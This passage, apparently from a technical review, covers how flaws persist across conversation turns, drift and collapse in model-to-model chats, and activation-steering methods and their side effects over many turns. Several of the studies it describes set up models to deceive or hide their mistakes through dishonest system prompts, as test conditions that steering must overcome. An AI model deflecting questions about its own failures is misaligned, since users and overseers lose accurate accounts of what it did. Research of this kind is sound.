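An experiment with 103 school maths problems gave a more objective measure, since each problem has one right answer. The user revealed each problem piece by piece over several turns. Models did worse this way than when they saw the whole problem at once, and removing their earlier replies from the conversation reversed part of the drop. In some of the cases this fixed, the model had invented a missing detail early on and kept using it after the user supplied the real one.

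The main comparison cannot show whether flaws build up, because the earlier replies were already in the collections, usually written by other models, and the new answers never became part of the history. The researchers also ran a smaller test in which each model saw its own previous answers. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better without those answers, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave higher-quality answers with them. The DeepSeek result was fragile, because the model did slightly better with the full history when GPT-5 judged only the final answers and not the reasoning. The user messages stayed fixed in this test as well, so no user could object to a strange answer.

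The benefit of keeping old replies is also hard to predict. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the turns where keeping the full history would produce a better reply, but it scored only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### When models talk to each other

If a second model takes the user's place, almost all the text in the context comes from models. These conversations can settle into an attractor state, a style or theme that they keep reaching from different starting points.

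The best-known case is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The company connected two copies of the model, gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom", and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns. Nearly all of them soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' existence, then to mutual thanks. By turn 30, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

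The company called this theme a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. The model also reached the theme within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations in automated safety tests, where the other side was pursuing a set task.

The topics that models drift toward vary. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page summarising later tests of the same kind, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5, and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4, consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of conversations, far below the original figure. The two figures are hard to compare because the tests used different instructions and may have counted topics differently.

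Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such states in debates on 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition. Some debates were between two copies of one model and others between different models, and most ran for 20 turns. An embedding program turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content had similar lists. Ko and Geiping then subtracted each topic's average list, which left mainly differences in approach and style.

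When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies tended to land in a region of their own. Repeated runs ended up in similar places, and so did runs in which neither side had a position to defend. As evidence that the regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the first model's replies. All eight models score above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08. But this score can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points is

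spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

and dividing that by the spread of A always gives at least 1. Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2.

Better evidence comes from a test of whether the final replies group more by model or by topic. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by model scored 0.07 and grouping by topic −0.03. The tendency to group by model is real, since shuffling the labels almost never produced a score as high, but the models' regions overlap a good deal.

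The models also differed noticeably in how much they commented on the conversation itself. A judge model scored this from 0 to 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* lists a matching theme for Haiku. The habit also spread to other models, which commented on the conversation more when they debated Haiku than when they debated their own copies.

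When different models debated each other, they usually ended closer together than when each debated itself, by 23.6% on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash closed none of it. Haiku moved the least towards its partners. How far a flaw spreads may therefore depend on the model that receives it as well as the one that produced it.

### Has variety really collapsed?

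An attractor state need not involve mode collapse, in which outputs converge on a few forms or themes. Ko and Geiping measured how much each model's replies varied across the 20 topics. From the first turn to the last, this variation shrank by 13–40% for three models, grew by 31–51% for four, and more than doubled for Claude Opus, whose debates lasted only ten turns. The first-turn figures are doubtful, though, because six of the eight models have exactly the same one, which suggests that it describes the shared opening message and not their own first replies.

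In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer exchanges. They had three copies of a model write to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and ran this three times for each of five models. They then measured the distance between the content of each ten-round stretch and that of the opening stretch, where 0 meant the same content and about 1 meant unrelated content.

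New words kept appearing throughout, but the content quickly reached a plateau and stopped moving away from the opening. Over the last 500 rounds, its average distance from the opening was only 0.19. Reddit discussions between people, matched for topic and length, scored 0.14 higher on the same measure. A separate score for the variety of ideas within a stretch of text fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. The evidence that these exchanges stay within a narrow range is therefore stronger than the evidence that the range keeps shrinking.

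Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to restore variety, including several inference-time interventions, but none worked reliably. Steering a model away from agreement reduced its tendency to agree by 58% but did not widen the range of its content. Raising the randomness of word choice in the model Phi-4 from the minimum to a very high setting multiplied its vocabulary by about 36, but its content moved even less than before, probably because text that random is much the same everywhere. With only three runs per setting for each model, the study could have missed modest improvements.

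A single model repeatedly given its own output levelled off in a similar way, so the narrowing does not require several models. It does not require a long history either. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, paired two models from different companies, neither trained as a chat assistant, and gave each only the other's latest message. In 35 of 50 conversations, the pair fell into repetition within 25 turns.

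### What a human user adds

In an ordinary chat, the user regularly adds text that the model did not write. More than a third of the later user messages in Huang and colleagues' sample were new requests, and many others told the model what to change. These messages can reduce how much earlier replies affect later ones, because they give the model something to respond to besides its previous reply.

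A copy of the model is less likely to do this because it shares the tendency that needs correcting. Ko and Geiping mention that this could explain the bliss theme, with each side returning a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, which would be a carry-over above 1. In Claude Opus 4, the growth sometimes stopped only when the messages were nearly empty.

Outside input does not always help. When Kong and colleagues inserted unrelated material every 30 rounds, the conversations did not become more varied. In the speech experiments by Kim and colleagues, PersonaPlex still looped when its partner was told to react to odd remarks. Serval's corrections worked much better, perhaps because they gave the model the exact number it needed for its next reply.

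None of these experiments replaced one of the models with a person while keeping everything else the same, so the corrective effect of a human user remains an inference. People can also make matters worse. A user who enjoys an assistant's flattery may flatter it back, and certain kinds of conversation with human-like users can draw a model away from its usual persona.

### Consequences for interventions

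If steering or a decoding limit puts a flaw into a reply, the model can copy that flaw into later replies, even after engineers have switched the intervention off. Whether it does depends partly on the task. Suppose steering makes a shop's assistant gush about a delivery date. The assistant has little reason to reuse that reply if the customer next asks how to return a pair of shoes. But if the customer wants help revising a complaint letter that the assistant wrote under steering, the assistant has to work from a draft that contains the same gushing.

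How much earlier replies affect later ones also depends on the model. Thinking mode protected the Qwen3 models from planted errors in arithmetic, but that result may not extend to tone or style. All four models in Huang and colleagues' study could reason before answering, but GPT-5.2 still carried old code and false claims into new replies.

Engineers can most directly control which history the software keeps. Replacing the history with a one-sentence summary would probably remove a gushing tone but could preserve a wrong delivery date. Keeping only the last exchange removes a flawed reply after one more turn, but by then the next reply may have copied the flaw. Maiti and colleagues paired two models that each received only one message at a time, and most of the conversations still got stuck.

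## Constant steering over five to twenty turns

Three studies from 2026 kept steering on throughout a conversation and tracked its effects over five to twenty turns. In some tests the writing got worse while the intended trait persisted, and in others the trait faded.

### How engineers obtain a steering vector

To steer a model towards honesty, engineers first need examples of it answering honestly and dishonestly. Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In each one, the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about it. Llama-3.3-70B answered each question under two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The prompts differed only in their last instruction, which told the model either to report truthfully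 or to deflect.

The researchers recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over all the tokens of each answer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the honest answers average (4.4, 4.2) and the dishonest ones average (2, 1), the difference is (2.4, 3.2), which has length √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4. Dividing it by 4 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

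The software can now measure how far any activation (a, b) lies along this direction by computing its projection, 0.6a + 0.8b. The projection is 6 for the honest average and 2 for the dishonest one, so a threshold of 4 would separate them.

Herbster and colleagues got their direction and threshold from a logistic regression, a simple classifier they trained to tell the two kinds of answer apart. On Llama, its direction was almost the same as the difference between the averages. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion, the other main trait they studied. The classifier's main advantage was therefore the threshold.

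A steering vector also picks up accidental differences between the two sets of examples. If the honest answers happened to be longer, steering towards honesty would probably make replies longer.

### Fixed and selective steering

The study compares a method that steers every token by the same amount with two that steer only tokens below a threshold, *m*. In the formulas, *h* is a token's activation, ρ is its projection, *u* is the direction of length 1, and α sets the strength. Δ is the gap between the honest and dishonest averages, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest answers' projections.

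- Fixed-strength steering: *h*′ = *h* + α·Δ·*u*, for every token
- Target-projection steering: *h*′ = *h* + (μ + α·σ − ρ)·*u*, only if ρ < *m*
- Mirror-projection steering: *h*′ = *h* + 2α·(*m* − ρ)·*u*, only if ρ < *m*

A token with the activation (3, −1) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1, which is below the threshold of 4.

With α = 1, fixed-strength steering adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The activation becomes (5.4, 2.2), and its projection rises from 1 to 5.

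Target-projection steering with α = 0 moves the token's projection to the honest average of 6. It adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the token, which gives (6, 3).

Mirror-projection steering with α = 1 moves the token as far above the threshold as it was below. The token was 3 below it, so the method adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), which gives (6.6, 3.8), with a projection of 7.

The methods differ more on tokens that need little or no correction, as the same settings show for two other tokens:

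| Projection before steering | Fixed-strength | Target-projection | Mirror-projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Fixed-strength steering pushes the third token far above the honest average, even though the token was already above it. The selective methods don't change that token. Mirror-projection steering also makes only a small change to the second token, which was just below the threshold.

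The conversation tests used much stronger settings. For honesty, fixed-strength steering used an α of 4, which moved every token by four times the gap between the two averages. Mirror projection also used an α of 4. Target projection used an α of 36, which put the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. The shift is smaller than that number suggests, because σ describes averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. For compassion, α was 2 for fixed-strength steering, 24 for target projection and 3 for mirror projection.

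Selective steering depends on a threshold to separate text that needs correction from text that doesn't, and errors in that separation probably also limit activation capping, a related method for preventing persona drift. On Llama, many neutral tokens fell near or below the honesty threshold, so target-projection steering altered them unnecessarily. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%. With mirror-projection steering, it dropped only to 78.9%, probably because this method barely moves tokens near the threshold. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, target-projection steering towards honesty changed the MMLU score by less than a point.

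### Honesty and compassion over several turns

Herbster and colleagues instructed the steered model in its system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, so the steering had to overcome that instruction. An unsteered copy of the model played the user.

The honesty test had 20 scenarios of five turns each, including a secret access key posted in public code and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. At each turn, the simulated user asked about one part of the failure that the model was supposed to hide. The researchers scripted these questions, but the user pressed further when the model left something out. The compassion test had 40 unscripted conversations of ten turns each, in which the user played an emotionally overwhelmed person seeking support.

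The software steered all tokens, including those of the system prompt. In single replies, steering only the tokens the model generated raised honesty from 24 points out of 100 to 38–42, while steering all tokens raised it to 62–77. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the text it was given.

The researchers chose the strength of each method from single replies. They looked for the highest trait score that kept coherence at about 90% or more of its normal level. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, gave these scores out of 100:

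| Condition | Honesty | Coherence in honesty test | Compassion | Coherence in compassion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed-strength | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target-projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror-projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Fixed-strength steering does not look dangerous on these scores. In the honesty test, it was as coherent as the selective methods. In the compassion test, its coherence was only one point lower than the unsteered model's with the same prompt.

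All three methods restored honesty and compassion and maintained them throughout the conversations. Coherence also remained stable in the five-turn honesty test. In the ten-turn compassion test, coherence declined under fixed-strength steering but not under the selective methods.

The researchers also tracked reused sentences and four-word sequences, both of which tend to increase even without steering. They counted a sentence as reused if its cosine similarity to one from an earlier turn was above 0.8.

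The share of reused sentences can rise a lot even without steering. If a sentence has a 2% chance of matching something in each earlier turn, the expected share is 2% at the second turn and about 17% at the tenth, even though the model's habits have not changed.

In both tests, fixed-strength steering produced the most repetition and mirror-projection steering produced the least. In the honesty test, repetition with mirror-projection steering stayed close to that of the unsteered model with the honest prompt.

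A third measure counts repeated four-word sequences within a single reply, which avoids the upward bias. In the honesty test, it stayed below 5% for every method. In the compassion test, it rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9 under fixed-strength steering, rose less under target-projection steering and stayed stable under mirror-projection steering. Longer replies also contain more repeats, so growing reply length could explain part of the rise. Fixed-strength steering towards compassion lengthened single replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, but at twice the strength used in the conversations.

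Under fixed-strength steering, the average projection of the replies was high from the start and stayed at about the same level, so stronger steering at later turns is unlikely to explain why the side effect grew. This growth would be expected if earlier replies were influencing later ones. Under the selective methods, the average projection was much lower and moved towards that of the unsteered model with the good prompt.

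The rise from 4% to 18% over nine turns would fit the simple model of accumulation with a carry-over of about 0.8 and a plateau of about 21%, if unsteered replies had no internal repetition. But they do contain some, and two values aren't enough to tell whether the rise will level off or continue.

Part of the mirror method's advantage may come from weaker steering, since its single replies also showed less honesty and compassion. Target-projection steering is a better comparison because it scored slightly higher than fixed-strength steering on honesty (77 against 75), and it still caused less repetition. Steering fewer tokens, or steering them by different amounts, seems to reduce the side effect.

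### A cleaner vector over twenty turns

Xenos and colleagues still added a vector in the same fixed way, but tried to remove accidental differences from the vector itself. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, uses examples of many concepts. It averages the activations for each concept, then takes the mean of those averages. The starting vector runs from this overall mean to the target concept's average.

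The method then filters this vector. For any direction in activation space, it can calculate

score = *S*(target) − *r* × average *S*(other concepts)

where *S* is the average squared distance of a concept's examples from the overall mean along that direction, and *r* sets how heavily the other concepts count. With *r* = 1, a direction on which the target scores 9 and the others average 2 gets a score of 7. A direction on which the target scores 9 and the others average 12 gets −3. The second direction probably reflects something the concepts share, such as topic or length. The method finds the few directions with the highest scores and removes the part of the vector that lies outside them.

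To check that the filter works, the researchers built a biased training set for ten concepts, with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. Without the filter, the steering score (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 0.565 with balanced examples to 0.306 with biased ones. With the filter, the score on the biased set was 0.543. The unfiltered vector was close to the topic direction (a cosine similarity of 0.849), while the filtered one was nearly unrelated to it (0.071).

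The software scales the steering vector to the length of each token's activation, so that *h*′ = *h* + α·‖*h*‖·*u*, where *h* is the activation, ‖*h*‖ is its length and *u* is the steering vector with its length set to 1. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. There is no threshold, so the added vector has the same relative size for every steered token.

The conversation test used Qwen3-8B and five concepts, including textures, mathematical operations, and islands and geographical locations. It covered 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The first user message was an ordinary request, and the other 19 were scripted follow-ups that fitted any subject but required the model to use its earlier replies.

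A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table shows the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three:

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Standard mean-difference vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
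| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the standard vector, the model expressed the concept as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but by the end most of its replies were unreadable. Xenos and colleagues attribute this to repetition loops. The cleaner vector did much better, but the share of non-fluent replies still grew from 2% to 17%.

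Linear-AcT, which transforms the activations at several layers instead of adding one vector, became less fluent and expressed the concept less often. By the last turns, 59% of its replies were on concept, but only 37% were both on concept and fluent. The 22% that were on concept but not fluent made up nearly all of its non-fluent replies, which were 24% of the total.

A steering method can score well on fluency while having almost no effect. Two other methods in the test, PCA and SEA, kept at least 98% of replies fluent to the end, but no more than 4% of those late replies were on concept.

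The system prompt was an instruction to work the concept in throughout the responses. It caused no loss of fluency, but the model followed it less often in later turns. By the end, the cleaner vector scored 80% on the combined measure and the system prompt scored 71%. Each figure comes from 90 replies, so the gap is about eight replies, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. Chance could explain that gap, but not the standard vector's fall from 65% fluent replies to 13%.

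The judge's standard for fluency is also imprecise. In a separate study of 296 single replies, 23 people ranked the steering methods in the same order as the judge but gave fluency scores that were 0.33 points higher on average. Their fluency ratings of individual replies correlated only weakly with the judge's, at 0.19. The judge rated the fluency of each reply on its own, so a reply that copied an earlier one word for word could still score well. The measures of repetition between turns used by Herbster and colleagues would detect such copying.

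Each method used the settings that worked best on the first reply. A weaker setting might have helped the standard vector over 20 turns, but the concept would then probably have appeared in fewer than half of its replies. Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than 20 turns may need a schedule that reduces the strength over time.

### Did greedy decoding favour the loops?

Xenos and colleagues used greedy decoding with no repetition penalty. With greedy decoding, a model cannot leave a repeated phrase by chance once that phrase becomes the most likely continuation. Loops may therefore have been more common in this test than they would be in a chat service that chooses tokens with some randomness.

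Steering was necessary for the collapse, at least in this model and with replies of this length. The unsteered model and the model with a system prompt also used greedy decoding for 20 turns, and all their replies in the first and last three turns counted as fluent, so greedy decoding alone cannot explain the collapse.

Randomness does not prevent the problem either. Herbster and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.6, a moderate setting, and repetition still grew under fixed-strength steering. Their replies lost coherence, but much less severely than in the other study, where the standard vector's output collapsed. This difference cannot be attributed to decoding, because the two studies also used different models, vectors, strengths and conversations. A direct test would run the same vector at the same strength with both kinds of decoding.

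Too much randomness can also cause failures. *DIAL* (2026) reports a test of a new kind of steering on single replies from Llama-3.1-8B. When tokens were sampled from the entire vocabulary, 41.6% of steered replies degenerated into word lists or nonsense, compared with 2.9% of unsteered ones. When the researchers limited sampling to the 64 most likely tokens, no steered replies degenerated. The problem barely appeared in the five other models they tested. Whether a steering vector is safe may therefore depend on the decoding rule.

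### When the steering itself fades

The method in that study, also called DIAL, takes a written instruction such as "Write like Shakespeare" and a number α for how strongly the model should follow it. A small added network reads the instruction and computes a new direction *u* and threshold τ for each token. If the token's projection ρ is below the threshold, the software moves it up to the threshold:

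*h*′ = *h* + (τ − ρ)·*u*, only if ρ < τ

It may then adjust the length of the new activation. On Gemma-2-9B, the model used for the conversation test, it almost restores the original length.

During training, the added network learns to imitate a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the instruction in its prompt:

new probability ∝ (probability without)^(1−α) × (probability with)^α

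Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary effect of the instruction, and higher values exaggerate it. For example, if the instruction raises a word's probability from 10% to 20%, α = 2 gives 0.2² / 0.1 = 0.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

DIAL is barely selective at high strength. When giving Gemma a persona, it altered 33% of tokens at α = 0.5 but 93% at α = 2, the setting used in the conversations.

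For each of 100 concepts, they joined ten separate requests into one scripted conversation and kept all of the model's replies in the context. DIAL steered every turn, while an ordinary prompt gave the instruction only once, in the first user message. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
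| Instruction in first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Without steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16. Measured from that baseline, DIAL lost about 30% of its effect between the first and second turns, then about 7% per turn on average.

Some requests leave less room for a concept than others, so a lower score at turn 10 could reflect a harder request. To rule this out, the researchers also tested each request on its own. Over turns 2 to 10, DIAL scored 0.65 points lower in the conversation than on the same requests asked alone, so the earlier text in the context must have weakened the steering.

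DIAL was originally trained only on single requests. In a second version, the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests and changed nothing else. Training this version took 12 hours of GPU time instead of about four. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. The fading therefore came largely from a mismatch between the training examples and long contexts, which more suitable training can correct.

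The comparison with the ordinary prompt is less favourable to DIAL than it looks in the table. The ten requests were separate tasks, so the model may have treated the instruction as part of the first one. That would explain why the instruction lost more than half of its effect by the second turn, which is very fast for a gradual loss of attention. When the researchers repeated the instruction in every user message, the prompt alone scored 1.27 for the concept at turn 10, well above the original DIAL. Combining the repeated instruction with DIAL raised the score to 1.62.

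The conversation results provide little information about side effects, because the overall score combines concept, relevance and fluency and does not show which changed. The score stayed steady in the second version, which suggests that fluency did not collapse. In single replies from the persona test on Gemma, however, coherence fell from 98 points without steering to 74 at α = 2. An ordinary prompt produced a slightly stronger persona with a coherence of 84. It is unknown whether the drop from steering grows over ten turns.

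### Telling the failures apart

A combined score can make opposite problems look alike. In the test by Xenos and colleagues, the share of replies that were both on concept and fluent fell by 26 points with the standard vector and by 20 points with the system prompt. Only fluency declined with the standard vector, only adherence to the concept declined with the system prompt, and both declined with Linear-AcT.

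A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. If the trait is fading, an engineer might turn up the steering. In *DIAL*'s persona test, increasing α from 1 to 2 raised the persona score from 76 to 91 but lowered coherence from 86 to 74. Training on longer contexts restored the trait without stronger steering. If fluency is falling while the trait holds, the engineer should reduce the steering or apply it to fewer tokens.

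How fast a trait fades may also depend on the user's messages. The follow-ups in the Qwen3-8B test referred back to earlier replies, so a reply about islands would lead to another about islands. This may be why the cleaner vector's share of on-concept replies rose from 95% to 98%. The requests in the DIAL test were unrelated, and each one prompted the model to move away from the concept. The two tests also used different models and steering methods, so the effect of the user's messages remains a guess.

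Better steering methods have slowed the growth of side effects but have not reliably stopped it. With the cleaner vector, about one in six late replies still fell below the fluency standard, and repetition within replies still rose under target-projection steering. Only mirror-projection steering kept repetition stable, over ten turns and with a somewhat weaker trait. Neither group combined a cleaned vector with a threshold, although the two changes address different causes of damage. Cleaning removes unwanted content from the vector, while a threshold avoids steering tokens that do not need it.

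All three studies kept steering on at every turn, so their results can't be used to separate the effects steering had through the text from those it had through the attention cache.

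## Whether the damage travels through the text or the stored activations

Xenos and colleagues used a standard steering vector in 20-turn conversations, and most replies were unreadable by the end. The damage could have come from the text of the earlier replies, from the altered keys and values in the attention cache, or from both.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the damage travels through the text, engineers have to change the transcript, for instance by deleting a damaged reply or having the model rewrite it. If it travels through the cache, they can keep the transcript and recompute the keys and values with steering off. Steering fewer tokens could help in either case, so an improvement from doing so does not show which explanation is right.

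Recomputing the cache without steering removes only the effects of steering that the text does not carry. If steering made a reply gloomy, the unsteered model's activations will still reflect the gloomy text. A clean cache is one computed without steering, even if a steered model wrote the text.

### Steering at 36 paragraph breaks

Vitenko's VERS method steers reasoning models to re-check their work less often by adding a vector in a fixed direction at paragraph breaks. At full strength, the vector is as long as the activation itself. Kang and colleagues had reported in *Prompt-activation duality* (2026) that steering every token made output incoherent after a few turns, so Vitenko wanted to rule out a build-up in the cache. If output also became incoherent within a long answer, VERS might be shortening answers only because the model broke down and stopped early.

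In the test, Qwen3-1.7B answered 120 maths questions without steering, with steering at every paragraph break, and with a random vector of the same length at the same places. A steered answer had about 36 such breaks. Vitenko then counted the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait":

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
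| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect did not fade, and it depended on the vector's direction, since the random vector barely changed how often the model expressed doubt. Counts of these expressions cannot show whether the effect grew, because they were already close to zero in the first paragraphs. Repetition and paragraph length are more useful for detecting damage. Over the course of the steered answers, repetition fell and paragraph length stayed about the same.

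Vitenko's other test replayed 789 answers with and without the vector to measure its effect through the cache directly. At tokens right after a steered break, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without the vector was 793. At all other tokens, where the vector could act only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00. The ratio exceeded 10 for only 30 of 1.9 million tokens.

About 0.9% of the later tokens, or roughly 22 per answer, changed in probability by more than 20%. Most tokens in a maths solution are highly predictable, so their probabilities have little room to rise. But even a small change could alter the rest of the solution if it falls at one of the few points where several next tokens are plausible.

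The same kind of steering did have side effects on competition problems, where full-strength VERS lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by seven points and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. Because the effect through the cache was so weak, the switch probably began at the steered breaks and continued through the text. A paragraph that starts in Chinese is likely to continue in Chinese.

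These results may not hold for ordinary steering. The model was small, and Vitenko suggests that the edits may not have accumulated because VERS steers only at paragraph breaks. Xenos and colleagues steered every token the model generated.

### One steered token at the start

Zhu and Zhu studied a method they call Prefix Steering, which steers only a few tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They compared spans of one and five tokens with steering throughout the reply, using two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a given sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a maths problem in a box, and giving that answer in plain text instead.

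The short spans often kept much of the control that full steering gave, with a smaller loss of accuracy on general knowledge or maths questions. Full steering sometimes produced the intended behaviour more effectively. In the refusal test on OLMo 3 7B, however, longer spans added only modest control and reduced accuracy further. For each span, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy, so the full-steering result is not simply due to a badly chosen strength.

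In the answer-format tasks, steering at the start still influenced the format of the final answer, even though the model reasoned through a whole problem before writing it. In the refusal example, the word "Sorry" could have carried the effect forward. The opening words of a maths solution are less obviously connected to whether the answer will appear in a box, although the model might mention the format early on. A contribution from the cache is therefore plausible but not proven.

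### How a steered token can act like an added instruction

Zhu and Zhu also worked out how a steered token could affect attention in the same way as an extra token in the prompt. Suppose the last token of the prompt has attention weight *a*ₙ and value *v*ₙ, and an added instruction token would have weight *a*ₚ and value *v*ₚ. Here the weights are the ones before attention divides by their total. A steered last token can replace both tokens if its weight is *a*ₙ + *a*ₚ and its value is

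*v*′ = (*a*ₙ·*v*ₙ + *a*ₚ·*v*ₚ) / (*a*ₙ + *a*ₚ)

For example, if the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the instruction token has weight 3 and value 6, together they add 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. A single token with weight 4 and value 5 adds the same amounts, so the attention output is identical. A suitable steering vector exists if some change to the activation alters the token's weight but not its value, because the two can then be set separately.

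The proof assumes that the activations of all other tokens stay fixed, and it covers only one attention head in one layer. In a running model, a change in one layer alters the activations in the layers above, and any change in the words alters everything that follows. Even if the other activations stay fixed, the vector is designed for one query. It also works exactly for some other queries, but for the rest the error can grow with their distance from the queries where it is exact. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B showed this growth, and the errors were usually larger when more tokens were steered.

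Zhu and Zhu also tested replacing many weakly steered tokens with one strongly steered token. If four tokens receive equal attention and each has a steering strength of 0.1, steering only one of them would require a strength of about 0.4 to have a similar effect. In a test with 128 steered tokens, the strength predicted by this rule matched full steering most closely on average, out of those they tried. They warn that such a close match may also reproduce full steering's loss of accuracy.

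Switching steering off at turn 6 therefore may not restore the model's original behavior. Even if someone rewrites the steered replies in the transcript, any altered keys and values that the server still uses can keep affecting later replies, like an instruction that doesn't appear in the text.

### Crossing the text with the cache

Researchers can separate the effects of the text and the stored activations by varying each independently. They take two transcripts of the same scripted conversation, one from a steered model and one from an unsteered model, and run each through the model with the steering vector on and with it off. In all four cases, they then switch steering off, so that the vector cannot act directly on the next reply, and score that reply.

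| | Clean cache | Steered cache |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | No intervention | Cache path alone |
| Steered text | Text path alone | Both paths, as in ordinary use |

Suppose 4% of sentences in the next reply are repetitive with clean text and a clean cache, and 20% with steered text and a steered cache. The other two combinations then show which remedy would work:

| Steered text, clean cache | Clean text, steered cache | What follows |
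|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | The text carries the damage, so recomputing the cache will not help |
| 4% | 20% | The cache carries the damage, so recomputing it is enough |
| 12% | 12% | The two effects add up, so each remedy removes half the damage |
| 4% | 4% | The damage needs both paths, so either remedy is enough |
| 20% | 20% | Either path can cause all the damage, so engineers need both remedies |

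Vitenko's direct test compared the two caches on steered text only, so it could measure the effect of the cache but not the effect of the text itself.

### A test with choices instead of writing quality

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested all four combinations in seven models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their steering vector represented valence (how positive or negative an emotional state is), but they measured a choice rather than the quality of the writing.

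In each conversation, the model spent 12 turns describing two imaginary places with arbitrary names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The software steered the model during the six turns about one zone but not during the six about the other. With steering off, the software then asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. Berg and Kaiser compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two names.

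The main results come from 300 conversations with OLMo-2-32B. Positive steering led to more positive descriptions, and the model tended to prefer the zone it had described that way. This tendency remained after the researchers recomputed the cache without steering, so that preference came through the text. With the original cache, the preference generally changed more steeply with steering strength, which means the cache also had its own effect.

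In another 160 conversations, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and the software applied the vector only while building the cache. The shift in preference was about as large as the cache effect in the first experiment. In one of these conversations, the steered cache raised the odds of choosing the zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1, although the text was identical.

Both the text and the cached activations affected choices in five of the seven models. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect through the cache. The cache could also override the text. When the researchers rebuilt the cache with the vector reversed, the model could come to prefer the zone with the less positive descriptions.

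The cache effect generally grew when the number of steered turns per zone rose from one to six at the same strength per turn. Altered entries from several turns can therefore add up, as they must if the cache is to explain the decline over multiple turns. At the same total strength, one strongly steered turn usually had a larger effect than six weakly steered ones, so steering fewer turns is not safer if engineers raise the strength to compensate.

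The size of the cache effect depended little on whether the text was steered or clean. In a matched comparison, the difference was detectable in three models, at 11–16%. The effects of the text and the cache are therefore nearly additive, so recomputing the cache would undo only part of the shift.

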